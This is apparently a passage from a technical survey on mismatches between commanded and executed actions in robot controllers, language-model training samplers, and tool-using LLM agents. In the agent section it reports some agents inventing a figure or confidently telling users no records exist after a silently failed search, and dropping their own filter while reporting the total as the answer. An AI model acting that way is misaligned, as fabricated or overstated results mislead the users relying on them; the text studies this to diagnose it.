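When a layered robot fails, giving its controller subgoals known to be good helps locate the problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports such a test on a block-pushing task. The controller succeeded in 73.3% of trials when its subgoals came from recorded trajectories, so the planner's subgoals were the main weakness. The planner chose sequences that scored well at the final predicted step but gave the controller no useful targets along the way.

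In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm whose planner had no subgoals failed every attempt to pick up and place a cup or a box. Subgoals chosen by hand raised its success rate to 80%, and a system that generated its own reached 70% for the cup and 60% for the box. But another planner with the same subgoals succeeded only 20% and 10% of the time, so good subgoals don't make up for a poor model of how the arm moves.

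Sometimes a controller succeeds without using the subgoal. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the planner sends target positions to a controller that also sees the camera images and the instruction. When they replaced each target with the arm's current position, in effect a command to stay put, the success rate on a set of long tasks didn't fall. The controller had learned to work from the images and the instruction, and the planner's targets had almost no effect on its actions. A planner trained on the results of such a system would receive credit for commands that had little effect.

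Xie and colleagues then fed the target into every layer of the controller's network and added noise to it in training, so that the controller couldn't rely on a shortcut. Success on the long tasks rose from 91.0% to 96.2%, and erasing the targets now lowered success by 7.4 percentage points. On three tasks with a real two-armed robot, success rates stayed about the same.

### Returning the outcome to a vision-language planner

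A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, can look at the scene again after each attempt. *VLCP* (2026) has such a model write a short control program for a robot, with no training on robot data. Every few steps, the model receives new images, the robot's state and a summary of how that state has changed, and rewrites the program. The robot succeeded in 35.1% of trials, compared with 3.5% when the model wrote the program only once per trial. It recovered from 27.3% of failed grasps.

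Detecting a failure helps little if the planner has no command that would correct it. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to fetch a hammer but reached for a mushroom. The planner detected the mistake, but the controller couldn't follow instructions such as "move up and right", so the planner could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot made the same mistake again. The paper's remedy is a controller trained to accept several kinds of command, including movements and points in the image.

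One approach is to restrict the planner. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), an agent for the video game Minecraft, lets its planner choose only the kinds of subtask that its controller can perform. Each subtask has visible signs of success and failure and a time limit. This approach resembles action masking and depends on someone knowing what the controller can do.

A planner can also learn its controller's limits from simulated outcomes. *DreamPlan* (2026) uses a learned video model to predict the outcomes of different plans, and trains a vision-language planner to prefer the plans that work. Success rates rose by 15 to 40 percentage points over the untrained planner, depending on the task.

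Feedback can help less than planning further ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a planner looking five steps ahead succeeded in 23% of episodes when it never checked the real outcome and in 30% when it checked after every step. Looking thirty steps ahead without any checks gave 36%. Checking corrects the planner's estimate of the current state, but a planner with too short a horizon still chooses poorly from there.

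### Past actions in the planner's internal model

Many learned planners have a memory that works like an observer, and its estimates become wrong in the same way if it receives the commanded action instead of the executed one. Suppose the vehicle's planner has learned to estimate how slippery the floor is by comparing the vehicle's actual speed with the commanded speed. If it commands 12 m/s and a limiter reduces the command to 10 m/s, the planner will wrongly estimate that the floor is slippery and slow down for dry corners.

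Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Execution Gap*, measured the effect on DreamerV3, which has a memory of this kind and is built around a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. The executed actions differed from the commands because of network delays and lost messages rather than a limiter, but the wrong input enters the memory in the same way. The researchers kept the trained networks unchanged and varied only which past action the memory received. The table shows how much the return rose when the memory received the executed action, as a share of the return without disturbances.

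| Disturbance | Change in return |
|---|---|
| Fixed delay of one step | +3% |
| Fixed delay of two steps | −1% |
| Random delay | +13% |
| Lost messages | +18% |
| Messages out of order | +19% |

Much of the benefit disappeared when the executed action arrived one or two steps late. To supply it on time, Wen and colleagues had the actuator attach a receipt to each observation, recording the action that had produced it. The receipts were correct in all 30,000 steps they tested.

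The benefit also depended on how the model had been trained. Models trained on executed actions predicted better and got more reward when they received those actions, but models trained on commands didn't always improve. A model trained on commands that take effect two steps late learns that delay, so if it then receives executed actions, it will predict their effects two steps too late.

TD-MPC2, the other system in the study, uses its world model to simulate sequences of future actions and picks the best. Giving it the current executed action didn't help enough, because its predictions still assumed that future commands would arrive on time. It performed better when the predictions used the actions that would actually be executed. Likewise, a planner that looks ahead under a speed cap should apply the cap to each simulated command.

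In practice nobody knows future delays, so Wen and colleagues sent the actuator the whole planned series of commands, which it kept following whenever a new command failed to arrive. This raised average performance under disturbances from 28% to 73% of the undisturbed level. But on a walking task, it cut the return of planners trained with a fixed two-step delay from 256 to 52, probably because they had already learned to compensate for the delay.

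A planner can also get information from executed actions that it can't get from a single image. *PACE-WM* (2026) includes a test in which a simulated arm starts in similar positions but moves in opposite directions. A planner with a memory of executed actions succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 59% for one with a memory of past images. The comparison didn't include a memory of commands, so it shows that the action history helps but doesn't measure how much performance would drop if that history were wrong.

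Even a correct record of a robot's movements can reach the model in the wrong form. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (Apon, Hasan and Rahman, 2026) found three differences in how the training and test code for a widely reused navigation model encoded the same movements. For instance, the test code measured movement relative to the direction the robot first faced, while the training code used its current direction. Correcting all three differences, without retraining, cut the error in predicted images by 42%, but correcting only one, a constant offset, increased the error. The corrections did not measurably improve control, and the model's own planning code did not contain the fault.

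If the executed action isn't available, a signal that the command was clipped can still help somewhat. *Neural Network Adaptive Control with Long Short-Term Memory* (2023) gives a recurrent network an extra input that is 0.1 or −0.1 when the control signal hits a rate limit in either direction, and 0 otherwise. This made the network's corrections smoother, but the system tracked its target only about as well as before.

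### Commands that encode force

Replacing a command with what the robot achieved can also destroy information. Many robot arms accept only a target position and behave like a spring stretched between the hand and that target. When something blocks the hand, the force is roughly

F = K(p* − p)

where p* is the commanded position, p the actual one and K the stiffness. To press on a table, the planner has to command a position below its surface. *ForceHarness* (2026) reports that a target 15 mm beyond the point of contact produced 10 to 11 newtons on a real arm. The planner never expects the hand to get there.

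Suppose someone demonstrates wiping the table, and the data set stores the position the hand reached as the action. A policy trained on these records will command a position on the surface, where the spring exerts no force, so the cloth will touch the table without pressing on it. Recording the position reached helped the navigating planner, but here it would cause the same loss of pressure.

Teleoperated data often has this structure. In *LocoPilot* (2026), a person moves a leader arm, and the robot's follower arm tracks it with a spring-like control law. An estimate of the contact forces goes back to the person's hand. When the follower presses on something, the leader's position moves ahead of the follower's, and the distance between them reflects the force. *Intention assimilation control for accurate tracking with variable impedance in teleoperation* (2026) sends the follower the position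 the leader was aiming for, instead of the position it reached.

However, the same gap can have other causes. In *PAPRLE (Plug-And-Play Robotic Limb Environment)* (2025), a gap opens when the operator keeps squeezing after the gripper has closed on an object, in which case the excess command is a request for force. A gap also opens through ordinary clipping, when the operator moves faster than the robot's speed limit allows. *KUKAloha* (2026) treats a gap near the end of a joint's range as a mistake and pushes the leader arm back to discourage the operator from going further.

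Storing both the commanded position and the position reached preserves the gap between them. Storing only the commanded position makes these cases indistinguishable, while storing only the position reached loses information about the force. With both stored, a learner could use a force reading or a flag from the limiter to identify which kind of gap it is.

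## What happens when a language model's tokens are masked or its answer is cut short?

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and separate software called the sampler draws one. The sampler is a limiter because it may rule out some tokens before drawing and it stops the answer at a maximum length.

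Unlike a planner that remembers only its own commands, a language model has a correct record of its text so far, because it receives each emitted token as input for the next step. But it isn't told which tokens the sampler ruled out, and it usually isn't told how many tokens it has left. Much of the harm occurs in training, because the training program may update the model as if the sampler had changed nothing.

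### Drawing from a shortened list

Suppose the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A common setting called top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches a chosen share, here 80%. The sampler therefore keeps only the first two and rescales them to add up to 1:

0.5/0.8 = 0.625,  0.3/0.8 = 0.375

A related setting, top-k, keeps only a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Both settings prevent the sampler from drawing a very unlikely token that could ruin the answer.

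If a trainer assumes that the sampler chose from the full list of tokens, it gives a probability of 0.5 to a token that the sampler drew with probability 0.625, an error by a factor of 0.8. The factor compounds to 0.11 over ten such tokens and to about one five-billionth over a hundred. Real samplers usually cut less. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) reports experiments in which the kept tokens held 99% of the probability on average. But even a factor of 0.99 per token compounds to 0.00004 over 1,000 tokens.

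A language model's trainer can't avoid the error by recording the unclipped command, as a robot's trainer can. The sampler removes some candidate tokens before it draws one, so there is no unclipped token to record.

### When the error cancels

The basic update is a policy gradient, as in the robot examples. If the sampler draws token a and the answer has advantage A, the update changes the scores from which the model computes its probabilities by

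Δz = ηA(e_a − π)

where η is again the step size, π is the model's list of probabilities, and e_a is a list with 1 for the drawn token and 0 for the rest. Suppose the advantage is 1 whichever token the sampler draws. With the full list, the changes average to zero, as they should when no token is better than another. With the shortened list, they average η times

(0.625, 0.375, 0, 0) − (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) = (0.125, 0.075, −0.15, −0.05)

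Training then favours two tokens only because the sampler kept them. If the advantage is −1, the signs reverse and training favours tokens that the sampler never drew.

The error therefore cancels if positive and negative advantages balance across tokens. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, generates several answers to each question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. The advantages then add up to zero over the answers, but they may not over the tokens, because wrong answers tend to be longer. If a correct answer has 100 tokens with an advantage of 0.5 and a wrong one has 300 tokens with −0.5, the average per token is −0.25.

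Wang and colleagues prove that, for any sampler that favours likely tokens, a positive average advantage concentrates the model's choices on fewer tokens, and a negative one spreads them out. Balancing the advantages across tokens removes most of this effect, but not all. In their runs, failed answers had more positions where the model was unsure and the sampler cut more, so the effects at different positions didn't cancel.

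They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a sampler that kept the 20 most likely tokens and then the top 95% by probability. When the trainer counted over-length answers as failures, the model's choices became increasingly random, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 46% to zero within 50 steps. Balancing the advantages delayed the rise in randomness by 17 or 18 steps but did not prevent it. When the trainer instead used the sampler's shortened list of tokens, accuracy reached 69% after 100 steps.

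The standard correction for data from the wrong distribution is to weight each token by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the sampler. This left 98% of the drift, because the weight only multiplies each update by the share of probability that the sampler kept. In the example, it multiplies all four average changes by 0.8, which doesn't change their signs.

Wang and colleagues also tested a 9-billion-parameter model that started at 78.7% accuracy. After ten more training steps, its accuracy was 75.3% with the uncorrected trainer, 84.2% with the corrected one, and 84.0% with truncation turned off. Part of the gain may be recovery from the 20 uncorrected steps the starting model had already been through. The effect also varies between models. In a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, the randomness of the output changed by only about an eighth as much.

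### Keeping the mask

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's open-weight model, describes a remedy called Keep Sampling Mask. For every token it draws, the sampler saves a mask recording which tokens it allowed. The trainer then sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the allowed tokens' probabilities to sum to one. In the example, the trainer gets the same probabilities as the sampler, 0.625 and 0.375, so a constant advantage again has no effect on average. DeepSeek found that combining top-p sampling with this mask kept the model's language consistent during training.

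Microsoft AI (2026) adopted the method for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. It reports that training could diverge within a few steps when the trainer kept adjusting tokens that the sampler had excluded. The method requires the system to store the masks and send them to the trainer. This takes more resources at a higher top-p setting, and Microsoft AI settled on 97%.

Another solution is to stop truncating during training, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) does. The sampler and trainer then use the same list, but the sampler occasionally draws very unlikely tokens that truncation would have excluded. Of 55 reports and public recipes that disclosed their training sampler, Wang and colleagues found seven that used neither solution and trained with an uncorrected mismatch.

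The sampler and trainer can differ in ways other than truncation. Samplers often use less precise arithmetic to save money, which also changes the probabilities. In *Sampler Replay*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) argue that the trainer should be a tool for improving the sampler, since the sampler is what people will use. Their method saves the sampler's internal values as well as its output scores and inserts both into the trainer's calculation. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a model trained this way, with less weight on tokens where the two programs disagreed most, scored 55.9% after 600 training steps, compared with 45.6% for a method equivalent to inserting only the output scores. On a larger model, the two methods finished tied.

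Keeping the mask when computing the update makes the update correct for the model together with its sampler. But the update gives no direct signal about the excluded tokens, so if someone later turns truncation off, the model may produce tokens that this training did nothing to discourage.

### Stopping an answer at a length cap

Long answers take a lot of computation to generate, so designers cap their length during training. If the cap is far too low, the model learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a first attempt to train a model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with a cap of 256 tokens. The cap cut off every answer, so every answer failed and every advantage was zero, much as when all of a robot's commands lie beyond the limit. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3.

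A cap that cuts off only some answers is harder to notice. Suppose a question takes 9,000 tokens to work through and the cap is 8,000. One attempt reasons correctly until the cap stops it, while another guesses the right answer after 500 tokens. The grader gives the unfinished attempt −1 and the guess 1, so training makes every step of the correct reasoning less likely.

Giving unfinished answers a low score makes sense if the same cap will apply when people use the model, because an unfinished answer is useless to them and the model should learn to be brief. If the cap exists only to save money during training, the low score discourages reasoning that would have worked.

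*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced two changes to the scoring. Overlong filtering leaves unfinished answers out of the update, so the model learns nothing from them either way. The other change is a graded penalty, which the trainer adds to the reward for correctness. For an answer of L tokens it is

0 if L ≤ 16,384

(16,384 − L)/4,096 if 16,384 < L ≤ 20,480

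−1 if L > 20,480

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the model is penalized for length before it reaches the 20,480-token cap.

The researchers added their changes one at a time to a GRPO run on a 32-billion-parameter model. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
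| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38 |
| + graded length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + skipping questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The two length measures account for 9 of the 20 points, but the evidence for filtering is stronger. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for its own model's 32-attempt AIME score. Filtering's 6-point gain is well beyond that, while the other measure's 3-point gain is less certain. These comparisons don't account for differences between training runs, and the order in which the researchers added the changes may have affected how much each appeared to help.

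### When filtering helps

Later experiments suggest that filtering helps most when the cap is short. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four stages with rising caps and tested each stage with and without filtering. Filtering clearly helped at a cap of 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off about 30% of answers. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the unfiltered model did better, by about 1 point on AIME and up to 3 points on coding tests, because it had learned to answer more concisely. The unfiltered model kept a smaller lead when both could write up to 64,000 tokens.

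*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that filtering out unfinished answers helped substantially with a cap of 8,000 tokens and much less with a cap of 20,000. Its explanation is that the unfinished answers at the higher cap were mostly repetitive or would never have ended, so a low score was fair. At the lower cap, more of them contained reasoning that just needed more room.

*VL Norm* (2025) reports that neither of DAPO's measures helped in a test on Countdown with a 3-billion-parameter model. Filtering led to the longest answers, probably because the model was no longer penalized for exceeding the cap. The graded penalty led to the shortest answers, which limited how much the model explored.

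Filtering out unfinished answers can even make most answers unfinished. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on coding problems with PPO, which compares answers with a critic's estimate rather than a group average. When they excluded unfinished answers from the training data for both the model and the critic, the share of answers that hit the length cap rose towards 100%.

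They prove that, with an accurate critic, this kind of filtering maximises the average reward of the finished answers, however few there are. Suppose unfinished answers get zero reward. A model that finishes 90% of its answers and averages 0.6 on them earns 0.54 overall. A model that finishes 10% and averages 0.9 on them earns 0.09 overall, but filtered training would favour the second model because its average on finished answers is higher.

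The remedy is to filter only the model's updates and let the critic learn from every answer. Unfinished answers then lower the critic's estimate, so finished answers look better than average. In the experiment, this gave a higher reward and fewer unfinished answers than filtering both or neither, although training was not fully stable.

GRPO has no critic, but a similar approach can use the group's average reward. When training research agents, *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) leaves unfinished attempts out of the update but still counts their rewards in the average.

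The effect of filtering out unfinished answers depends on whether sampling is truncated. Filtered answers still lower the average reward but contribute no negative advantages, so the average advantage per token tends to be positive. In the 2-billion-parameter runs, it was 0.30 with filtering and −0.08 when unfinished answers counted as failures. When the trainer did not correct for truncated sampling, filtering therefore narrowed the model's choices, while counting unfinished answers as failures widened them. Without truncated sampling, the two rules had nearly the same effect on the model's randomness. A comparison of the two rules may therefore partly reflect the uncorrected sampling.

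Designers can also avoid much of the problem by raising the token cap as the model improves. Microsoft AI started at 8,000 and doubled the cap in stages to 128,000.

### Masks that enforce a grammar

Software that reads a model's output often needs it in a strict format, such as JSON. In grammar-constrained decoding, the sampler checks the text so far against the format's rules and masks every token that would break them. Each emitted token goes back to the model, so the model's record of the text stays correct. But the mask changes how likely the model is to give each complete answer.

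*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the rule is that exactly one of them must be 1. The valid answers are 001, 010 and 100. The model gives them equal probability, so under the rule each should have a probability of 1/3.

The mask allows either value for the first digit, so half of the answers start with 1. All of those must be 100. The half that start with 0 are split between 001 and 010.

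| Answer | Unmasked probability | Factor from masking | Masked probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 |

The factor arises because the sampler rescales the remaining probabilities whenever it masks a token. When the model writes 001 or 010, the mask removes half of the probability at one token, which doubles the answer's chances. When it writes 100, this happens at two tokens, so the answer's chances double twice. Masking therefore favours answers containing tokens that the model would often not have chosen freely.

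The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with five-digit binary strings in which the valid answers are 00000 and anything that starts with 1. All 17 valid answers are equally likely under the model, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion accumulates over the steps and can become large when the allowed tokens hold little of the model's probability at many steps. Masking changes little if the model would almost always have followed the format without it.

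To get the right distribution, the sampler would have to look ahead. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule, which multiplies each token's probability by

(chance of a valid answer after this token) / (chance of a valid answer before it)

In the three-digit example, an unmasked answer is valid with probability 3/8, and one that starts with 1 is valid with probability 1/4. The correct probability of starting with 1 is therefore 1/2 × (1/4)/(3/8) = 1/3. For a real model, calculating these probabilities is impractical because it means adding up the probabilities of every possible valid continuation. Letting the model write freely and discarding invalid answers also gives the right distribution, but it takes many attempts if valid answers are rare.

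*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that constrained decoding in general can make a model's output repeat endlessly. This happens more often with smaller models. Penalising repetition helps in some cases but does not remove the distortion.

*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model and its grammar mask together as one policy, rewarding complete answers produced under the mask. If the mask tends to force the model into poor answers after a certain token, the rewards favor avoiding that token. This training doesn't restore the model's original distribution.

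## What do language-model agents do when a tool quietly changes their request?

A language-model agent acts through tools, such as a database or a command line, by writing requests that other software carries out. That software may change a request before carrying it out. The model has a correct record of the text it wrote, but often not of what its tools did.

### What the transcript contains

To use a tool, the model writes a call containing the tool's name and a value for each parameter. The harness passes the call on, often through a wrapper that translates it for a vendor's server. The server runs a query and returns a response, which the harness adds to the transcript, the running record of the conversation. The model receives the transcript as input for its next step.

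*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) writes the final step as

y = M(q, s, c, z)

where M is the model, q the user's question, s the standing instructions, c the call the model wrote, z the response and y the answer. The query that the server ran is not among the inputs. The call is the commanded action and the query is the executed one, so if the server discards part of the call, the transcript shows the full call next to a response to a different question.

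The tool's response sometimes reveals the change. Developers can add code to an agent's harness to rewrite a tool call before it runs. In an example from Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, the code redirects every file the agent writes to a separate test directory. If the agent asks to write `/report.txt`, the result names `/sandbox/report.txt`. The agent can compare the two paths, which it could not do if the response were only a number.

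### Three calls that expose an ignored filter

In the people search that Li and colleagues studied, the inflated total is recognizable as an error only when compared with the total from a search without a size range, which is identical. SilentProbe automates this comparison. It sends the query without the filter, then with a valid value, and then with an altered value that a language model might write, such as a synonym or a different separator.

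| Result with the altered value | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| Same as with the valid value (28,417 people) | The server understood it |
| Nothing, although the valid value finds people | Silent empty result |
| Same as without the filter (160,884 people) | Silently dropped filter |
| Anything else | Silently altered value |

The test compares the number of results and the first five records. It sends the unfiltered query twice because live data can change between calls. For example, one query returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042. The test excludes any parameter for which even the valid value makes no difference, since it could not detect a dropped filter there. This removed 42 of 135 parameters. Servers may always ignore some of those 42 parameters, so the test probably undercounts silent failures.

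The test can't detect a fourth kind of silent failure, in which the agent weakens its own request. In one car search, a parameter's description was "Vehicle condition: used or new", although the parameter also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested `used` in all 23 cases. The search returned 21 plausible cars, but not the kind the user wanted. The call was valid and the server carried it out correctly, so only a comparison with the user's question would reveal the problem.

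### Limits that software can check

Li and colleagues argue that silent failure depends on how a vendor publishes a limit. A tool's schema is a machine-readable description of its parameters. If the schema lists the permitted values, or specifies a format or numerical bounds, software can reject a bad value before it reaches the server, but it can't enforce a limit written only in prose.

Researchers tested 219 altered values on services from 27 vendors. Excluding values the server understood, all 111 tests of machine-checkable limits produced an explicit error, while 44 of 61 tests of limits stated only in prose failed silently.

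The researchers reached every vendor through Monid, a platform that checks requests against the schema before forwarding them. Monid's check produced 110 of the 111 errors, so the first figure shows that a validator enforces what a schema contains, but it is little evidence of how the vendors themselves would have handled those values. The second figure does describe the vendors, because those requests passed Monid's check.

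The authors disclose that they are affiliated with the company that runs Monid. The finding that validators prevent silent failure favours that company, which operates a validator, although the authors argue that the results are unflattering to the vendors rather than favourable to the platform. They have published an identifier for every call so that others can look up the results. Their sample was not random, because it included only read-only services on Monid that cost at most two cents per call and for which they could construct a valid request. The 219 tests covered only 71 parameters, so many of the tests are not independent.

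Li and colleagues also examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions of web interfaces (APIs) to find out how common unenforceable limits are. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any machine-checkable constraint, and 7.5% listed the permitted values. Parameters without constraints are not necessarily dangerous, since a search for a person's name, for example, needs no list of permitted values. By the paper's conservative count, at most 2.4% of parameters had a limit that appeared in prose but not in the schema, but 40.1% of the descriptions contained at least one such parameter.

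### What the user hears

Twelve models then received tasks in ordinary English, such as finding people in human resources. The service's description of its department parameter gave only one of the 18 accepted values, "executive", as an example. The models chose reasonable terms, but the service accepts `hr` and returns nothing for `human_resources`. All 88 attempts failed in this way. For two other parameters, whose descriptions listed every accepted value, only 9 of 178 attempts failed silently.

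When Li and colleagues put the accepted departments into the schema, failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. A schema list helps because models rarely depart from it (in 3 of 395 calls) and a validator can catch them when they do. In the car search, a complete list also reduced the number of requests the models weakened from 23 of 179 to 0 of 176.

This remedy is limited because the researchers found no accepted term for engineers among the department names they tried. A model that uses only listed names would have to choose a related one, such as `it` or `product`, which avoids an empty result but matches the original request less closely.

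In another experiment, the models could read the response, try again and then answer the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result, on questions such as how many engineers work at US companies.

| What the agent did | Share of the 94 runs |
|---|---|
| Tried again with a different request | 12% |
| Found any matching people | 0% |
| Told the user that there were none | 41% |
| Told the user so without any caveat | 28% |
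| Invented a figure | 12% |

One model answered that about 5 to 7 million people work in engineering, a figure from its training rather than the tool. Most answers included a caveat. In control runs where the search returned people, the models did not claim that there were none, so the false negatives came from the silent failure, not from a general habit of overclaiming.

Li and colleagues' 12% detection rate is a narrow measure, because some agents that didn't retry still warned the user that the filter value might be wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, counted any sign that an agent treated a result as a problem. Such signs appeared in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, compared with 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

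The retries failed because the agents worked through synonyms. One went from "information security" to "security" to "cybersecurity", but the accepted value was `it`. Another agent, looking for engineers, tried `engineering` twice, then left the filter out and got 42,619,384 people, and then tried `technology`. Leaving out a filter is an easy way to check whether it caused an empty result. But the new total also includes people who aren't engineers, so an agent that reports it as the number of engineers has silently dropped its own filter.

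All 88 attempts failed because of one parameter at one vendor. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two more vendors, none of 355 tool calls produced a silent empty result. One of these services didn't document its language codes, but every model still used `en` for English. Undocumented values cause this problem only if they are also hard to guess.

### Other services and stronger models

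Silent failures also occur on services unrelated to Monid. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent deliberately flawed requests to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored a filter with a plausible but wrong name and returned the unfiltered total with a success code. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. Three services ignored a correctly named filter if its value contained a typo. Eleven of the 15 failed silently in at least one way.

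The researchers also tested whether more capable models avoid the problem. In their benchmark, an agent counts records in a local catalogue, and the researchers can introduce faults into its server. Seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74% of runs with a silent fault, and three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did so in 59% to 89% of them. Of those three, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate when the server worked, with 98.6% correct answers, but was wrong most often when there was a silent fault. The catalogue returned only a total, so the agents had no records that could have revealed the mistake.

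Real services gave similar results. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation of nine public APIs, the open-weight models reported a wrong count 90% of the time and the GPT-5.6 models did so 58% of the time. The GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes on the same tasks with the correct documentation. Their errors came from relying on the changed documentation and on a response that appeared to confirm it.

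### Tools that lower a number

Some tools literally clip a request by reducing a quantity in it. Google's *Pagination*, a design rule for services that return long lists, tells developers to do this. If a program asks for 5,000 records per page and the maximum is 1,000, the service should lower the number to 1,000 instead of returning an error. It must return an error if the number is negative.

The rule includes a way to detect that the list is incomplete. Each response carries a token for fetching the next page, and only an empty token means the list has ended. The service may return fewer records than requested at any point, so a short page may not be the last. The service doesn't report that it clipped the request, but an agent can still detect and fetch the missing records if the wrapper passes on the token.

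When Dip and colleagues asked 14 APIs for more records per page than their limits allow, six returned fewer records with a success code, six rejected the request, and two supplied the larger page. *Resolver pagination limits*, guidance for the common query language GraphQL, lists three policies for an excessive page size (lower it, reject it or warn) and suggests lowering it by default. A library of agent tools from DataRobot also lowers the page size, but returns a note stating the maximum it applied.

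Harnesses set limits of this kind as well. According to Anthropic's reference for Claude Code, its programming agent, an agent can set a time limit for a command, and the harness reduces any value above the maximum instead of rejecting the call. Suppose the maximum is 10 minutes and an agent allows 30 for a set of tests. If the harness stops the tests after 10 minutes and the result doesn't include the time allowed, the agent may conclude that they take more than 30. The harness can also substitute a different model when an agent requests a particular one for a second agent to which it delegates work. It reports to the developer's own code which model started the work.

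### Limits that get lost between layers

A limit that a database's website makes clear can disappear before it reaches the agent. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 biological and medical resources that agents can use through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. They compared each resource's website, its API, the ToolUniverse wrapper and the agent's answer to find information that went missing without notice. They confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. Of these, 52 came from the API, 25 from the wrapper, and most of the rest from the database itself or the agent.

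Many of these failures affect the response more than the request. The website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows how likely each peptide is to kill microbes, but the API omits this likelihood. The API of BV-BRC, a resource on bacteria and viruses, returns quality scores for each genome, but the wrapper discards them. An agent that receives a genome without its score has no sign that a score exists.

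Other failures change the agent's request. ChIP-Atlas, which covers proteins that bind to DNA, treats the modified protein phospho-SMAD3 as unmodified SMAD3. A search of EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data, returns at most 1,000 rows, although the archive has more than 61,000 entries. If an agent presents those rows as the complete result, it turns a harmless cap into a false claim, a failure that Singh and colleagues call "silent amplification".

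Sometimes the agent had the right data but misread it. ChIP-Atlas scores evidence as −10 log₁₀(q), where q measures how likely a result is to be a false positive. A score of 500 means q = 10⁻⁵⁰, but the agent took it for a raw count.

The audit shows how limits get lost, but its figure of 91 out of 198 doesn't measure how often this happens in general, because the tests targeted likely problems that a language model had found in each tool's documentation. The tests also focused on gaps above the agent, which may be why the agent itself caused few of the failures. Singh and colleagues observed that the agent usually reported obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete.

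### How far the likeness to windup goes

Like a controller's memory, an agent's transcript can store the request in place of what happened, and this affects later decisions. Suppose an agent planning a mailing to vice-presidents gets the total of 160,884 instead of 28,417. It then uses that total to set a budget, divide the work among staff and estimate the number of replies. All three results are wrong, even though the agent's calculations are correct. The old total stays in the transcript even if the vendor repairs the search the next day.

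Dip and colleagues found a fault in the harness of ToolMaze, a benchmark for agents with unreliable tools. When a model wrote several calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but stored them all, so the model later treated the unexecuted calls as if they had run. The researchers changed the harness to store the reply only up to the first call. This is the same correction as giving an observer the executed action instead of the commanded one.

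An integral winds up because it keeps growing for as long as the target is out of reach. An agent's transcript also gets longer with each retry, but the error stays the same size. If an agent sends the faulty people search 20 times, it gets 160,884 each time.

A controller's integral shrinks at a predictable rate once the error changes sign, but a false total stays in an agent's transcript. The model may abandon it after a single correct result, or it may keep using the false figure. No equation gives the recovery time, so engineers can't choose a correction gain or prove that the agent will recover, as they could with anti-windup.

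A transcript also keeps each call and response, so a model or a person can go back and notice that two different queries returned the same total. An integral loses this kind of evidence because it combines all past errors into one number, so nobody can tell which errors occurred during clipping. A harness can also remove the evidence when it summarises a long transcript to save space. If the summary keeps the total but leaves out the query, nobody can check one against the other.

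An agent can still accumulate error steadily if it tracks its progress by adding up the amounts it requested. Suppose it reads a long list by requesting 500 records at a time, but the service silently returns only 100. If the agent starts its second request at record 501 and its third at 1,001, it skips 400 records each time. After ten requests, it has read 1,000 records but counted 5,000. This is the same mistake as estimating a vehicle's position from commanded speeds. A page token prevents the gaps because it marks where the previous page ended.

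## Does it help to tell an agent that its request was not carried out?

In most of the failures described in the last section, nothing in the transcript showed that a tool had changed or ignored part of a request. The obvious remedy is to tell the agent, and in recent experiments this often helped. How much it helped depended on what the report contained and whether the agent had an acceptable option other than answering.

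### Errors and empty successes

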